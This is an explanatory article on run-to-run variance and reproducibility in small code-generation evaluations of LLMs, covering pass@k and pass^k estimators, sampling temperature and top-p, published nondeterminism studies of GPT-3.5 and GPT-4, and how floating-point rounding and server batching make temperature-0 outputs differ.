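# Run-to-run variance and reproducibility in small evaluations of LLM code generation

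## What a small code-generation evaluation measures

A code-generation evaluation measures how often a large language model (LLM) writes programs that work. Researchers give each model the same programming tasks and count how many it solves. Many of these evaluations are small, with a few dozen tasks or fewer, one wording of the prompt, and one answer per task from each model. They report the results as a table of percentages. If somebody runs the same study again a month later, the percentages will probably be different. In this setting, reproducibility concerns how much the percentages change and why.

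### From task to score

*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) introduced Codex, an early code model from OpenAI, and set the pattern that most later work follows. Chen, Tworek and colleagues wrote 164 short Python tasks, called HumanEval, by hand. They did not take tasks from the web because Codex had been trained on a large part of GitHub, which already contained solutions to many existing problems. Each task has a function's name and arguments, a docstring (a comment that describes in English what the function should do) and an average of 7.7 unit tests, which call the finished function with some input and check the result. One of the easier tasks is to return a list with every element increased by one.

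The prompt consists of the function's name, arguments and docstring. The model writes the rest one token at a time, where a token is a word or a fragment of one. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, the software around it picks one, and the model computes the next probabilities from the text including that pick. A different pick near the beginning can therefore lead to a different program. A setting called temperature controls how often the software picks less probable tokens. For Codex, generation stopped once the model started something new, such as a second function or a print statement. The program then ran against the tests in a sandbox, an isolated environment that keeps bad code from doing damage. The model has solved the task only if the program passes every test.

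These evaluations use tests rather than comparison with a reference solution because a correct function can be written in many ways. Chen and colleagues also scored Codex's programs with BLEU, which measures overlap between texts, and found that incorrect programs often scored higher than correct ones.

Chat models tend to surround their code with conversation, so an evaluation must also extract the code. In *An Empirical Study of the Non-determinism of ChatGPT in Code Generation*, Ouyang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) added a line to each task requesting Python 3 code in Markdown, which sets code apart in a marked block. They then extracted the code from each response and ran it without repairs, with a three-second limit on each program.

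A model's score depends partly on the software used to test it. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) ran GPT-3.5-Turbo on HumanEval's tasks inside a test environment for agents, and the model twice called a built-in reporting tool instead of returning code. Both cases counted as failures, which lowered its score by 1.2 percentage points even though they gave no evidence about its ability to write Python.

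### The models

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2022 and 2023, are hosted services. Researchers send prompts over the internet and receive text, but cannot download the models. A general name like gpt-4 can point to different versions at different times. Ouyang and colleagues used gpt-4-0613, a dated snapshot that OpenAI promises not to change. Code Llama, from Meta, and StarCoder, from the BigCode research project, are open-weight models, so anyone can download their parameters, keep them and run them on their own machines.

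In 2023, hosted models scored well above open-weight ones on HumanEval. *A Survey of Large Language Models for Code* (2023) lists scores of 33.5% for the 7-billion-parameter Code Llama and 36.0% for the 13-billion-parameter version, against OpenAI's own figure of 67% for GPT-4. But the survey also cites 82% for GPT-4 from other work, and *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023) reports 88.4%. These three scores, all reported under the name GPT-4, span 21 points on the same 164 tasks. Different model versions and prompts may explain much of the spread, but a reader who sees only one of the scores can't tell that the others differ.

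These systems are now outdated. On HumanEval+, which has the same tasks as HumanEval but about eighty times as many tests, Li and colleagues measured 69.5% for a GPT-3.5-Turbo snapshot and 83.5% for a GPT-4-Turbo snapshot, while eight newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra, all scored between 90.7% and 95.2%. The best and worst of those eight differ by about seven tasks. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) call a benchmark saturated when its top models score close to the maximum and their scores no longer separate them reliably. They name HumanEval as an example, and they found saturation in 29 of the 60 benchmarks they examined.

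### Runs and two kinds of noise

A run is one pass through all the tasks with one generated answer for each. Chen and colleagues sampled many answers per task, which let them estimate how likely Codex was to solve each task on a single try. Their estimates for three example tasks were 0.9 for adding one to every element of a list, 0.17 for summing the odd numbers in even positions, and 0.005 for undoing a simple scrambling of a text.

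In an evaluation made of just these three tasks, Codex would solve 1.075 on average, or 36%, but no single run could produce that score. Codex would solve one task in about 76% of runs (a score of 33%), two in 16% (67%) and none in 8% (0%), so the published score would depend on the run. This is prediction noise, the part of a score's uncertainty that comes from the model answering the same task differently each time. Nearly all of it here comes from the tasks with solve rates of 0.17 and 0.9, because Codex almost always fails the hardest one.

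Replacing the middle task with one as easy as the first raises the average from 36% to 60% without any change to the model. This part of the uncertainty, called data noise, comes from having drawn these tasks rather than other, equally good ones.

Both terms come from *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025), which gives an example with only data noise. Two models answer 100 true-or-false questions, each always in the same way, and get 50 and 52 right. With a fresh 100 questions from the same source, either score would typically shift by about five, so a lead of two means very little. Rerunning the original questions would not reveal this, because both models would repeat their answers exactly. Wang allows that someone who cares only about these particular questions, as with a driving test whose questions are public, can ignore data noise. This exception seldom applies to a study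 meant to show which model writes better code.

Ouyang and colleagues reviewed 76 papers on code generation with LLMs and found that only 21.1% took into account that a model's answers vary between runs. *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026) still scores each condition from one answer per HumanEval+ task, using greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token.

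### pass@1, pass@k and pass^k

The usual score is pass@1, the probability that a single attempt at a task succeeds, averaged over the tasks. A study with one run estimates it as the fraction of tasks solved, and a study with several runs takes the mean of the single-run scores. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) reports that most papers on agents (models that use tools over many steps) estimate pass@1 from a single run, and that too few disclose how many runs they used. The number of attempts per task varies widely, even in careful studies. For example, *PythonSaga* (2024) notes that StarCoder's developers drew 200 answers per task from open models and 20 from models they accessed through a provider's API.

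Making more attempts per task also allows other measures. pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. It suits a user who can generate several programs and tell which one works. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a test of customer-service agents, added pass^k (read "pass hat k"), the probability that all k attempts succeed. This is more useful when an agent has to succeed consistently, as when it rebooks flights for an airline.

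Suppose a model makes m attempts at a task and c of them succeed. The standard estimates for that task are

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-\frac{C(m-c,\,k)}{C(m,\,k)}\qquad\qquad \text{pass}^{\wedge}k = \frac{C(c,\,k)}{C(m,\,k)}$$

where C(a, b) stands for the number of ways to choose b things from a group of a. The score for a whole study is the average of these values over its tasks. The formulas look worse than they are. Take one task with 3 successes in 10 attempts:

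- pass@1 is 3/10, or 0.30.
- For k = 2, there are 45 ways to pick two of the ten attempts. Two failures make up 21 of those pairs, and the other 24 contain at least one success, so pass@2 is 24/45, or 0.533.
- Only 3 of the 45 pairs consist of two successes, so pass^2 is 3/45, or 0.067.

Treating 0.30 as the true probability gives biased estimates of 1 − 0.7² = 0.51 for pass@2 and 0.3² = 0.09 for pass^2. Chen and colleagues show this bias for pass@k. Squaring 0.3 amounts to drawing two attempts with replacement, as *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) points out, so it sometimes draws the same attempt twice and counts one success as a pair. That makes pass^2 too high on average and pass@2 too low, here by 0.023 in each case. The error shrinks as m grows, but m is usually small in small studies.

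Pass@k and pass^k should also be computed for each task before averaging over tasks. If one model always solves half of the tasks and never solves the other half, and another solves every task half of the time, both have a pass@1 of 0.5. The first model's pass@2 and pass^2 are also 0.5, while the second model's are 0.75 and 0.25. Squaring the overall pass@1 to get pass^2 gives 0.25 for both models, which is half the correct value for the first.

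Real models differ in this way too. Codex solved 28.8% of HumanEval tasks with one attempt per task and 70.2% with a hundred. In *τ-bench*, GPT-4o completed about 61% of the retail tasks on a single attempt, but its pass^8 was about 25%. The choice of measure can also reverse a ranking on short coding tasks. In Li and colleagues' HumanEval+ runs, GPT-5.4 had a slightly higher pass@1 than GPT-5.6-sol (93.9% against 93.3%) but solved fewer tasks on all five attempts (88.4% against 92.7%).

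A study with one run (m = 1) has no pairs to count, so it can estimate only pass@1 and cannot tell the steady model from the erratic one.

### Reproducing and replicating

People use "reproduce" and "replicate" loosely, and computer scientists have defined them in opposite ways. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), which awards badges to papers whose results others have confirmed, swapped its two definitions in 2020 to match usage in other sciences, so the terms may have opposite meanings in older and newer papers. Under the current definitions, in ACM's *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020), a different team reproduces a result by obtaining it with the same procedure and measuring system, which in practice means using the original artifacts (scripts, prompts and data). A different team replicates a result by obtaining it with artifacts it developed completely independently.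 A single-run study has not even checked the weaker standard of repeatability, which ACM's *Artifact Review and Badging* describes as researchers reliably repeating their own computation.

Hosted models fit badly into this scheme. If a second team runs the original scripts and prompts on gpt-4 after OpenAI has put a newer version behind that name, the rerun is not a reproduction, because the measuring system has changed. It is not a replication either, because the tasks, prompts and scoring code all come from the first team. Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues (2025), in *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance*, had this problem when they tried to repeat published software-engineering studies that relied on OpenAI's models. They concluded that their work met neither definition and used the two words interchangeably. It is probably clearer to describe what was done,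 for instance "a rerun of the original scripts on a later version of the model".

Both ACM definitions also require the second team to obtain the measurement "with stated precision". A paper that reports 70% from one run has stated no precision, so a second team that gets 65% can't tell from the paper whether it has confirmed or contradicted the result.

### A study with twenty tasks

In a common kind of small study, researchers choose 20 programming tasks, write one prompt for each, and send every prompt once to model A and once to model B. If model A solves 14 tasks and model B solves 11, they report scores of 70% and 55% and conclude that A is the better programmer.

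Now another group repeats the study. It might only generate new answers. It might do so a year later, when the provider of model A has changed the model it serves under that name. It might also reword the prompt, apply a slightly stricter test, or draw 20 other tasks that are just as good as the first 20. In which of these cases would the scores change, by how much, and would A still be ahead?

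## How GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 vary when asked the same thing again

The closest way to repeat the twenty-task study is to send the same prompts to the same models and change nothing else. Any change in the scores is then prediction noise. For GPT-3.5, this noise was large on single tasks and remained at temperature 0, a setting many researchers chose to eliminate it.

### How a model picks a token

A language model first gives each possible next token a score, and a function called softmax turns the scores into the probabilities from which the software picks. At temperature T, a token i with score z_i has the probability

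$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Suppose the task is to return the largest number in a list, and only three tokens have a realistic chance of opening the function's body:

| Token | Score | Probability at temperature 1 | Probability at temperature 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| `return` | 2 | 0.665 | 0.867 |
| `if` | 1 | 0.245 | 0.117 |
| `for` | 0 | 0.090 | 0.016 |

At temperature 1, the exponentials of the three scores are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11. The most probable token, `return`, therefore has a probability of 7.39/11.11, or 0.665. Temperature 0.5 doubles the scores before the same calculation, which makes `return` more probable and the other two tokens less probable. Temperature 0 would mean dividing the scores by zero, so software uses greedy decoding instead and always picks `return`.

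After `return`, the model will probably finish with `max(numbers)`, which crashes on an empty list. After `if`, it will more likely check for an empty list. If one of the tests uses an empty list, the first token may determine whether the model solves the task.

A real program has many such forks. With ten forks like this one, the model has a 1.7% chance of choosing the most probable token at all of them at temperature 1 (0.665 to the tenth power) and a 24% chance at temperature 0.5. Many of the resulting programs are written differently but do the same thing, so the text varies more than the score.

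Another setting, top-p, limits which tokens can be drawn. The software selects tokens from most to least probable until their probabilities add up to at least p, then draws only from those. In the example, a top-p of 0.9 at temperature 1 keeps `return` and `if` and drops `for`. A top-p close to 0 keeps only `return`, whatever the temperature.

### Five answers to each of 829 tasks

Ouyang and colleagues measured how much responses to the same prompt vary, using 165 tasks from CodeContests (problems from programming competitions), 500 from APPS (a mix of introductory, interview and competition problems) and all 164 from HumanEval. They sent each prompt five times, in separate requests, to gpt-3.5-turbo-0125 at its default temperature of 1, and later did the same with gpt-4-0613. They also recorded what each program returned on every test, so they could compare failing programs as well as passing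 ones.

Their main measure is the output equivalence rate, the share of a task's tests on which all five programs give the same output. The output doesn't have to be right, and identical error messages count as the same output. For GPT-3.5 at temperature 1 they found:

| | CodeContests | APPS | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average share of tests passed | 0.16 | 0.42 | 0.63 |
| Average gap in tests passed between best and worst of five programs | 0.24 | 0.35 | 0.53 |
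| Tasks where this gap is 1.00 | 3.64% | 10.40% | 39.63% |
| Share of outputs on which all five programs agree | 0.09 | 0.27 | 0.39 |
| Share of outputs on which two programs agree (average over pairs) | 0.27 | 0.47 | 0.67 |
| Tasks with no output on which all five agree | 75.76% | 51.00% | 47.56% |

The last row, which people usually quote, is based on agreement among all five programs, which is a strict requirement. If four programs are identical and the fifth crashes on every test, the output equivalence rate is 0, even though six of the ten possible pairs agree completely. Ouyang and colleagues therefore overstate the result when they conclude from this row that in most cases GPT-3.5 writes programs with completely different behavior. On HumanEval, two programs for the same task agreed on about two thirds of outputs.

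The row on gaps of 1.00 matters more for a small study. A gap of 1.00 means that at least one of the five programs passed every test and at least one passed none. This happened on 65 of the 164 HumanEval tasks, and a study with one run would have counted each of those 65 as solved or unsolved depending on which program it got. The gap was rare on CodeContests mainly because most programs there failed most of the tests.

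Even so, the total score would have varied much less than the results on single tasks, because some tasks flip from failure to success while others do the reverse. If each of the 65 tasks had an even chance of success, which gives the most variation, the number of them solved would have a standard deviation (a typical distance from the average) of about 4, or 2.5 percentage points on HumanEval. In a study of 20 tasks, eight of them unstable (the same proportion), the standard deviation would be 1.4 tasks, or 7 percentage points.

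Some of the flipping may have little to do with programming skill. GPT-3.5 solved at most about 63% of HumanEval in these runs, because the share of tasks solved can't exceed the average share of tests passed. Li and colleagues measured 69.5% with much stricter tests. Ouyang and colleagues ran the extracted code without repairs, and when all five programs for a HumanEval task failed at temperature 0, the most common error they shared was a NameError. Python raises this error when code uses an undefined name, and a missing import line can cause it. A number of the 65 tasks may have flipped because some answers included a line of setup and others didn't.

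### Temperature 0

At temperature 0, the share of tasks on which the five programs had no output in common fell to 43.64% on CodeContests, 27.40% on APPS and 18.29% on HumanEval. Greedy decoding should have brought it close to zero. The likely cause is how providers' machines carry out the arithmetic, since tiny differences can change which token has the highest probability.

Lower temperatures made the programs more alike but not better, so comparing only average scores would miss the effect of temperature. On CodeContests, GPT-3.5's programs passed on average 15% of the tests at temperature 0 and 16% at both 0.5 and 1. The average gap between the best and worst of five programs grew from 11 percentage points at temperature 0 to 15 at 0.5 and 24 at 1.

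OpenAI's interface has a setting, n, that returns several answers to one prompt. At temperature 0, the five CodeContests programs from one request had identical text, while programs from five separate requests all agreed on only 37% of outputs. A study that uses n = 5 to estimate its noise at temperature 0 will therefore find almost none of the variation between separate requests. At temperature 1, it made little difference to the outputs whether the five programs came from one request or from five.

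*No Need to Lift a Finger Anymore?* (2023), an early study of ChatGPT on problems from the practice site LeetCode, also found that outcomes changed between trials at temperature 0, in this case when ChatGPT tried to fix its own failing code. In ten trials of one problem at temperature 0.7, ChatGPT succeeded three times in C, three times in C++, twice in Python and never in Java or JavaScript. A single run in Python would most likely have failed, and a single run in C might have succeeded and looked like an advantage for C.

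A model's output can change between runs without changing its score. In *Co-Located Tests, Better AI Code* (2026), fifty requests to Claude Haiku 4.5 with the same prompt at temperature 0 produced six distinct files, all of which got the same score on the study's own measure. The number of distinct outputs is therefore a poor guide to how much a score will vary.

### GPT-4 and the wording of the request

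Ouyang and colleagues describe GPT-4 as "slightly more deterministic" than GPT-3.5 at temperature 1. Their figures for CodeContests support a stronger word:

| | GPT-3.5, temperature 1 | GPT-4, temperature 1 | GPT-3.5, temperature 0 | GPT-4, temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average share of tests passed | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| Outputs on which all five agree | 0.09 | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
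| Outputs on which two agree | 0.27 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| Tasks with no output common to all five | 75.76% | 46.06% | 43.64% | 41.21% |

GPT-4 at temperature 1 was about as consistent across runs as GPT-3.5 at temperature 0, and lowering its temperature to 0 made little difference. Although GPT-4 was more consistent, it did not pass more tests than GPT-3.5.

GPT-4's token probabilities may have been closer to 0 and 1 than GPT-3.5's, which would leave fewer places where temperature could change the token chosen. Ouyang and colleagues did not test this. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) offers some indirect support. It measured how token probabilities shift between machines and settings, and found that the shifts were significant for probabilities between 0.2 and 0.8 but negligible near 0 or 1, so models with probabilities closer to 0 and 1 vary less.

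The same paper notes that short answers also vary less, because they contain fewer tokens that could change. This fits what Ouyang and colleagues found when they reworded the prompt. In one version they asked for code that was as concise as possible, and in another for a chain of thought, in which the model writes out the steps of its solution before the code. At temperature 1 the wording made little difference. At temperature 0, all five CodeContests programs agreed on 39% of outputs with the concise prompt, 37% with the basic one and 28% with the chain-of-thought prompt. But the chain-of-thought programs passed the most tests (19%, against 16% for the concise prompt and 15% for the basic one), so a researcher who picks the most consistent prompt may get less accurate code.

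### Does Tree of Thoughts prompting help?

*Revisiting the Non-Determinism of Code Generation*, by Sawadogo, Sabane and colleagues, was presented at SANER 2025, a software-engineering conference. It used the same three benchmarks and reported that Tree of Thoughts prompting greatly reduced variation in GPT-3.5's code, a much more hopeful result for prompts that ask for reasoning. In Tree of Thoughts, a model proposes several intermediate steps, judges them, and continues from the most promising ones. The paper's prompt template is simpler and tells the model to analyze the task, plan the coding steps and then generate the code. This is close to the chain-of-thought prompt that made answers less alike at temperature 0.

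Sawadogo and colleagues' headline comparison doesn't hold up because it uses two different measures. For Tree of Thoughts, they report 4.32% on CodeContests, 9% on APPS and 69% on HumanEval, which their table lists as shares of tasks with the worst possible gap in tests passed. They compare these with 72.73%, 60.40% and 65.85% from Ouyang and colleagues, which are shares of tasks with no common output. Ouyang and colleagues' figures for the gap are 3.64%, 10.40% and 39.63%. On that measure, Tree of Thoughts made almost no difference on CodeContests and APPS and did worse on HumanEval. Sawadogo and colleagues also describe the change on HumanEval, from 65.85% to 69%, as a less pronounced reduction, although it is an increase.

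The table lists a largest gap of 0.00 on all three benchmarks, which would rule out any task with a gap of 1.00. It also lists average variances of 1.57, 6.40 and 7.60 for pass rates, but five numbers between 0 and 1 can't have a variance above 0.3.

The edit distance is the number of tokens one has to change to turn one program into another. At temperature 1, it is 0.00 for programs from separate requests, meaning their texts were identical, but 60.17 for five programs from a single request on APPS. Both ways of sampling draw from the same probabilities and should give about the same variety, as they did for Ouyang and colleagues. The analysis may have compared copies of one answer. Whatever the reason, this study can't support the claim that Tree of Thoughts makes GPT-3.5's code more reproducible.

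### Temperature and top-p on Java methods

*Studying How Configurations Impact Code Generation in LLMs* (Donato, Mariani and colleagues, 2025) tested a later OpenAI model, GPT-4o, on 548 Java methods. Developers added these methods to public projects after GPT-4o's training data ended, so the model is unlikely to have seen them. Each prompt contained the method's name and arguments, its documentation and the rest of its class. The researchers called an answer plausible if it compiled and passed the developers' tests.

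GPT-4o received each prompt ten times at each of four temperatures, with top-p at 0.95. The share of plausible answers was 36.4% at temperature 0 and 37.7% at temperature 2, so pass@1 barely moved, as with GPT-3.5. The number of methods with at least one plausible answer in ten did depend on temperature and was highest at 1.2 and 2. For example, one method had to check whether the rows of a matrix differ in length. At temperature 0, GPT-4o got it wrong all ten times, with much the same mistakes, while at higher temperatures it sometimes produced a working version. There is therefore good reason to raise the temperature when reporting pass@10, but much less when reporting pass@1.

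The results for top-p are harder to believe. At temperature 1.2, the share of plausible answers rose from 37.6% with a top-p of 0.95 to 40.0% with 0.5 and 49.3% with 0. A top-p of 0 leaves only the most probable token, which amounts to greedy decoding, as does a temperature of 0. Top-p 0 and temperature 0 should therefore be nearly equivalent, but their scores were 13 points apart. Repeated requests at top-p 0 also kept producing new solutions, which should rarely happen with greedy decoding.

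Something other than top-p probably differed, perhaps the version of GPT-4o or the way the interface handled a top-p of 0, which Donato and colleagues note some implementations don't accept. Donato and colleagues recommend a temperature of 1.2 with a top-p of 0 and five requests. If top-p worked as defined, the temperature would have no effect, because only one token would be available to sample.

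### Open code models

Researchers can fix the version, settings and machine when they use an open-weight model, so repeated answers can be identical. *Generating Energy-efficient code with LLMs* (2024) reports ten runs with DeepSeek-Coder under greedy decoding and with Code Llama at its default temperature of 0.2. The code was the same in every run, with one exception. Greedy decoding explains this for DeepSeek-Coder. Code Llama was still sampling, but a temperature of 0.2 raises the probability of `return` to 0.993 in the three-token example, so ten short answers could easily match.

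Low cost is another advantage, because it allows many more samples. *How Beginning Programmers and Code LLMs (Mis)read Each Other* (2024) collected more than 2,000 student-written prompts and used the open model StarCoder to generate 200 programs for each. The students had seen one program per attempt, but the researchers considered pass@1 over the 200 programs a more stable measure of whether a prompt works. The standard error of a prompt's estimated success rate is at most 3.5 percentage points with 200 programs, while a single program can only give an estimate of 0% or 100%.

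Averages can hide variation in open models too. *Dataset-Level Metrics Mask Non-Determinism* (2026) tested LLaDA, which fills in masked tokens in parallel instead of writing from left to right. Across changes in numerical precision, LLaDA's HumanEval score averaged 31.1% with a standard deviation of only 0.6 points, but the paper's measure of disagreement between outputs for the same task was 0.48.

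### Repeated requests to newer models

*How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (Zhou, Wen and colleagues, 2026) sent 99 recent LeetCode problems to 16 models five times each, at a temperature of 0.3 where the provider allowed it. On average, 79.7% of the problems were either solved all five times or failed all five times, so only the remaining fifth could change the score between runs. The last two columns below, calculated from the paper's variances, give the standard deviation of a single run's score on these 99 problems and on 20 problems of the same kind.

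| Model | Average score | Solved all five times | Standard deviation, 99 problems | Standard deviation, 20 problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 59.6% | 47.5% | 2.3 points | 5.2 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 54.1% | 36.4% | 3.0 points | 6.6 points |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 84.0% | 73.7% | 2.2 points | 4.9 points |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48.7% | 36.4% | 2.6 points | 5.8 points |
| Qwen-Turbo | 34.7% | 32.3% | 1.1 points | 2.4 points |

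For most of these models, an identical rerun of a twenty-task study would typically give a score about one task above or below the model's average. Qwen-Turbo's score varies less because it nearly always solves or nearly always fails a given problem. The temperature was low (0.3), and the noise would probably be larger at 1.

Some newer models don't let users choose the temperature. *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) notes this about GPT-5 and therefore had it write test cases for the same 43 requirements three times. The success rate was close to 96% each time, but the number of valid test cases was the same in all three runs for only 33 of the 43 requirements.

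Current models still vary on tasks that are hard for them. In *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models*, Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune (2026) gave 15 models 17 tasks in finite element analysis, a method for simulating how structures bend and break. Each model attempted each task five times and could not run its code. Claude Opus 5 had a pass@3 of 90.6% but a pass^3 of 65.9%, so its success on many tasks depended on the attempt. The amount of variation differed greatly between tasks. Fourteen of the 15 models solved one mesh-generation task all five times, while another task, on the shape functions of a triangular element, had four successes in 75 attempts, so a study made up of tasks like these two would look almost perfectly repeatable.

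### The same wrong answer every time

A model's answers to the same task can all agree and still be wrong. Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence*, measured how often this happens with Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4.1-mini and the open-weight Qwen3-32B. They sampled up to ten programs per task at temperature 0.8 and looked for tasks where all ten behaved identically on the test inputs and were all wrong. This happened on at least 3% of HumanEval+ tasks, 10% to 16% of tasks in MBPP+ (a set of 378 beginner problems) and 18% to 32% of tasks in LiveCodeBench, which uses recent competition problems.

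One MBPP+ prompt asks for the maximum value in a list that mixes numbers and text. Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently wrote a function that returns the largest number, but the tests ignore decimals and expect the largest integer, which the prompt doesn't mention. More runs would make the failure look more certain, but they wouldn't show that the prompt was the problem.

Raising the temperature or generating more programs helps only partly. For GPT-4.1-mini, raising the temperature from 0.2 to 1.0 reduced the share of LiveCodeBench tasks with ten matching wrong programs from 38.5% to 30.1%. At a temperature of 0.8, generating 25 programs instead of 10 reduced the share from 32.4% to 26.4% on LiveCodeBench but left it at 3.0% on HumanEval+.

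## Why temperature 0 does not guarantee the same output

Five programs that GPT-3.5 wrote for a CodeContests task at temperature 0 agreed on only 37% of outputs, even though greedy decoding involves no random sampling. The most likely cause is rounding error in the model's arithmetic, which varies with what else the server is processing when a request arrives.

### Addition depends on the order

Models usually compute in BF16, a 16-bit number format that keeps only two or three significant decimal digits. The next number that BF16 can represent after 1 is 1.0078, so any result between the two has to round to one of them. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, add 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 in two different orders:

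- 0.0016 + 0.0027 is 0.0043. Adding 1 gives 1.0043, which is slightly closer to 1.0078 than to 1, so the total is 1.0078.
- 1 + 0.0016 is 1.0016, which rounds to 1. Adding 0.0027 gives 1.0027, which also rounds to 1, so the total is 1.

FP32, a 32-bit format with much finer steps, gives the same total for both orders here, but the order can still change the total of other sums. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He and Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, shuffled eight numbers 10,000 times, added them up each time, and got 102 different totals, although the exact total is zero. A language model computes sums with thousands of terms for every token it writes, so the order of addition can affect its token scores.

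### Batch size changes the order

The arithmetic runs on GPUs, processors that can do thousands of calculations at once. GPUs are most efficient when they process many requests together, so a server groups requests that arrive around the same time into a batch. The batch size depends on how many people are using the service at that moment.

Small programs called kernels divide each calculation among the GPU's cores, and the fastest way to divide it depends on the batch size. This affects the three operations in a typical model that add up long lists of numbers:

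- **Normalization** rescales a token's list of internal numbers by their typical size, which requires the sum of their squares. In a large batch, each core can add up one token's whole list. In a small batch most cores would have nothing to do, so the kernel may split each list among several cores and combine their partial sums, which changes the order of addition.
- **Matrix multiplication** has the same problem. GPUs also have special instructions for multiplying blocks of numbers, and a kernel may use different instructions for small batches, which add in a different order.
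- **Attention**, which lets a token draw on the tokens before it, also adds up over those earlier tokens. The order therefore depends on how the server has cut up a long prompt and how much of it is already in memory.

Thinking Machines Lab demonstrated the effect of batching by multiplying the first row of a matrix by a second matrix, first on its own and then together with the other 2,047 rows. The two results for that row should have been identical, but they differed by up to 1,669. The difference is unusually large because the calculation adds products as large as a million that mostly cancel out. A kernel is batch-invariant if a request's numerical result doesn't depend on which other requests the server processes with it.

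### Nearly tied tokens

Rounding errors change the output only when the top two tokens have almost the same probability. Yuan and colleagues show two runs of the same model that had produced identical text up to a certain point. In one run, the most probable next tokens were "know" at 49.75% and "have" at 43.91%. In the other, they were "have" at 46.65% and "know" at 46.64%. Greedy decoding therefore picked "know" in the first run and "have" in the second, and each run continued from different text.

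*Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (Cooper, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) measured how often the top two tokens nearly tie in three small open-weight models. At about 1% of positions, their scores were within 0.1 of each other, which makes the first token at most 10.5% more probable than the second. Moving the model to another type of GPU typically changed the gap by 0.063. These figures imply that roughly 0.3% of tokens would change, which gives a 26% chance of at least one change in a 100-token answer and a 95% chance in a 1,000-token answer.

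### Random thread order and mixture-of-experts routing

In an older explanation, which also starts from rounding, the variation comes from the timing of the GPU's parallel threads. If each thread adds its result to a shared total as soon as it finishes, the order of addition varies from run to run, even for the same calculation. Yuan and colleagues give this explanation.

Thinking Machines Lab rejects this account for the forward pass, the calculation that turns a text into scores for the next token. The GPU kernels in a typical forward pass don't add numbers in the order they arrive, although some other kernels do. When the company multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU, the results were bit-for-bit identical. A server that received exactly the same set of requests again would therefore return the same answers. A user can't arrange this, because other people send the other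 requests.

*LLM-42* (2026) also finds that forward-pass kernels don't add numbers in order of arrival and that their results depend on the batch. The experiments by Yuan and colleagues can't be used to tell which explanation is right, because they changed the batch size and the hardware rather than repeating one fixed calculation. The newer account has exceptions. *Batch Invariance*, from the documentation for vLLM, a widely used program for serving models, indicates that the usual code for LoRA (small sets of extra weights that adapt a model) does add numbers in order of arrival.

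Another early explanation, often applied to GPT-4, was mixture-of-experts routing. A mixture-of-experts model sends each token to a few of its many subnetworks, or experts. If an expert can take only a limited number of tokens per batch, other people's requests may affect where a token goes. This could add variation in some systems, but outputs can vary without it, as they did for the models Yuan and colleagues tested, which have no experts. Routing also wasn't a separate problem in Thinking Machines Lab's main test, which used a mixture-of-experts model.

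### A thousand identical requests

For that test, the company sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model, at temperature 0. It got 80 different texts of 1,000 tokens each, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. They first differed at Feynman's birthplace, where 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City".

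The company then replaced the kernels for normalization, matrix multiplication and attention with batch-invariant ones, which always add in the same order. All 1,000 texts were identical. This is strong evidence for the batch explanation, at least on this setup, because keeping the order of addition constant removed all of the variation. But the test used only one prompt and didn't score the outputs, so it doesn't show how much a benchmark result would vary.

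The fix made the model slower. In a separate test with the smaller Qwen3-8B, 1,000 answers of about 100 tokens took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 seconds with the first deterministic version and 42 seconds with an improved attention kernel.

### How much scores move across machines

Yuan and colleagues measured the accuracy of four open-weight models with greedy decoding on 12 setups, covering every combination of GPU type (L40S or A100), number of GPUs (two or four) and batch size (8, 16 or 32). They tested each setup in BF16, FP16 (another 16-bit format, with finer steps) and FP32. The table shows the standard deviation of accuracy across the 12 setups, in percentage points, for the easy problems in LiveCodeBench and for the 30 problems of AIME 2024, a math competition.

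| Model | Code, BF16 | Code, FP16 | Code, FP32 | Math, BF16 | Math, FP16 | Math, FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 1.67 | 1.28 | 0.37 | 9.15 | 5.74 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 2.31 | 1.92 | 0.29 | 4.60 | 6.00 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.79 | 0.48 | 0 | 1.71 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.25 | 1.92 | 1.30 | 0 |

The first two are reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before they answer and so have more chances to diverge. The paper's abstract describes the largest figure as "up to 9% variation in accuracy", which understates the spread. With a standard deviation of 9.15 points across 12 scores on 30 problems, the best and worst scores must differ by at least six problems, or 20 points, even though all 12 came from the same model, prompts and problems at temperature 0.

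The code scores varied much less, partly because there were more problems. This version of LiveCodeBench has 182 easy problems. On 20 problems of the same kind, the BF16 figures would correspond to standard deviations of about 2 to 7 points. In BF16, between 73% and 100% of the easy code problems got answers with different text on different setups, but most of those differences evidently didn't affect whether the program passed its tests.

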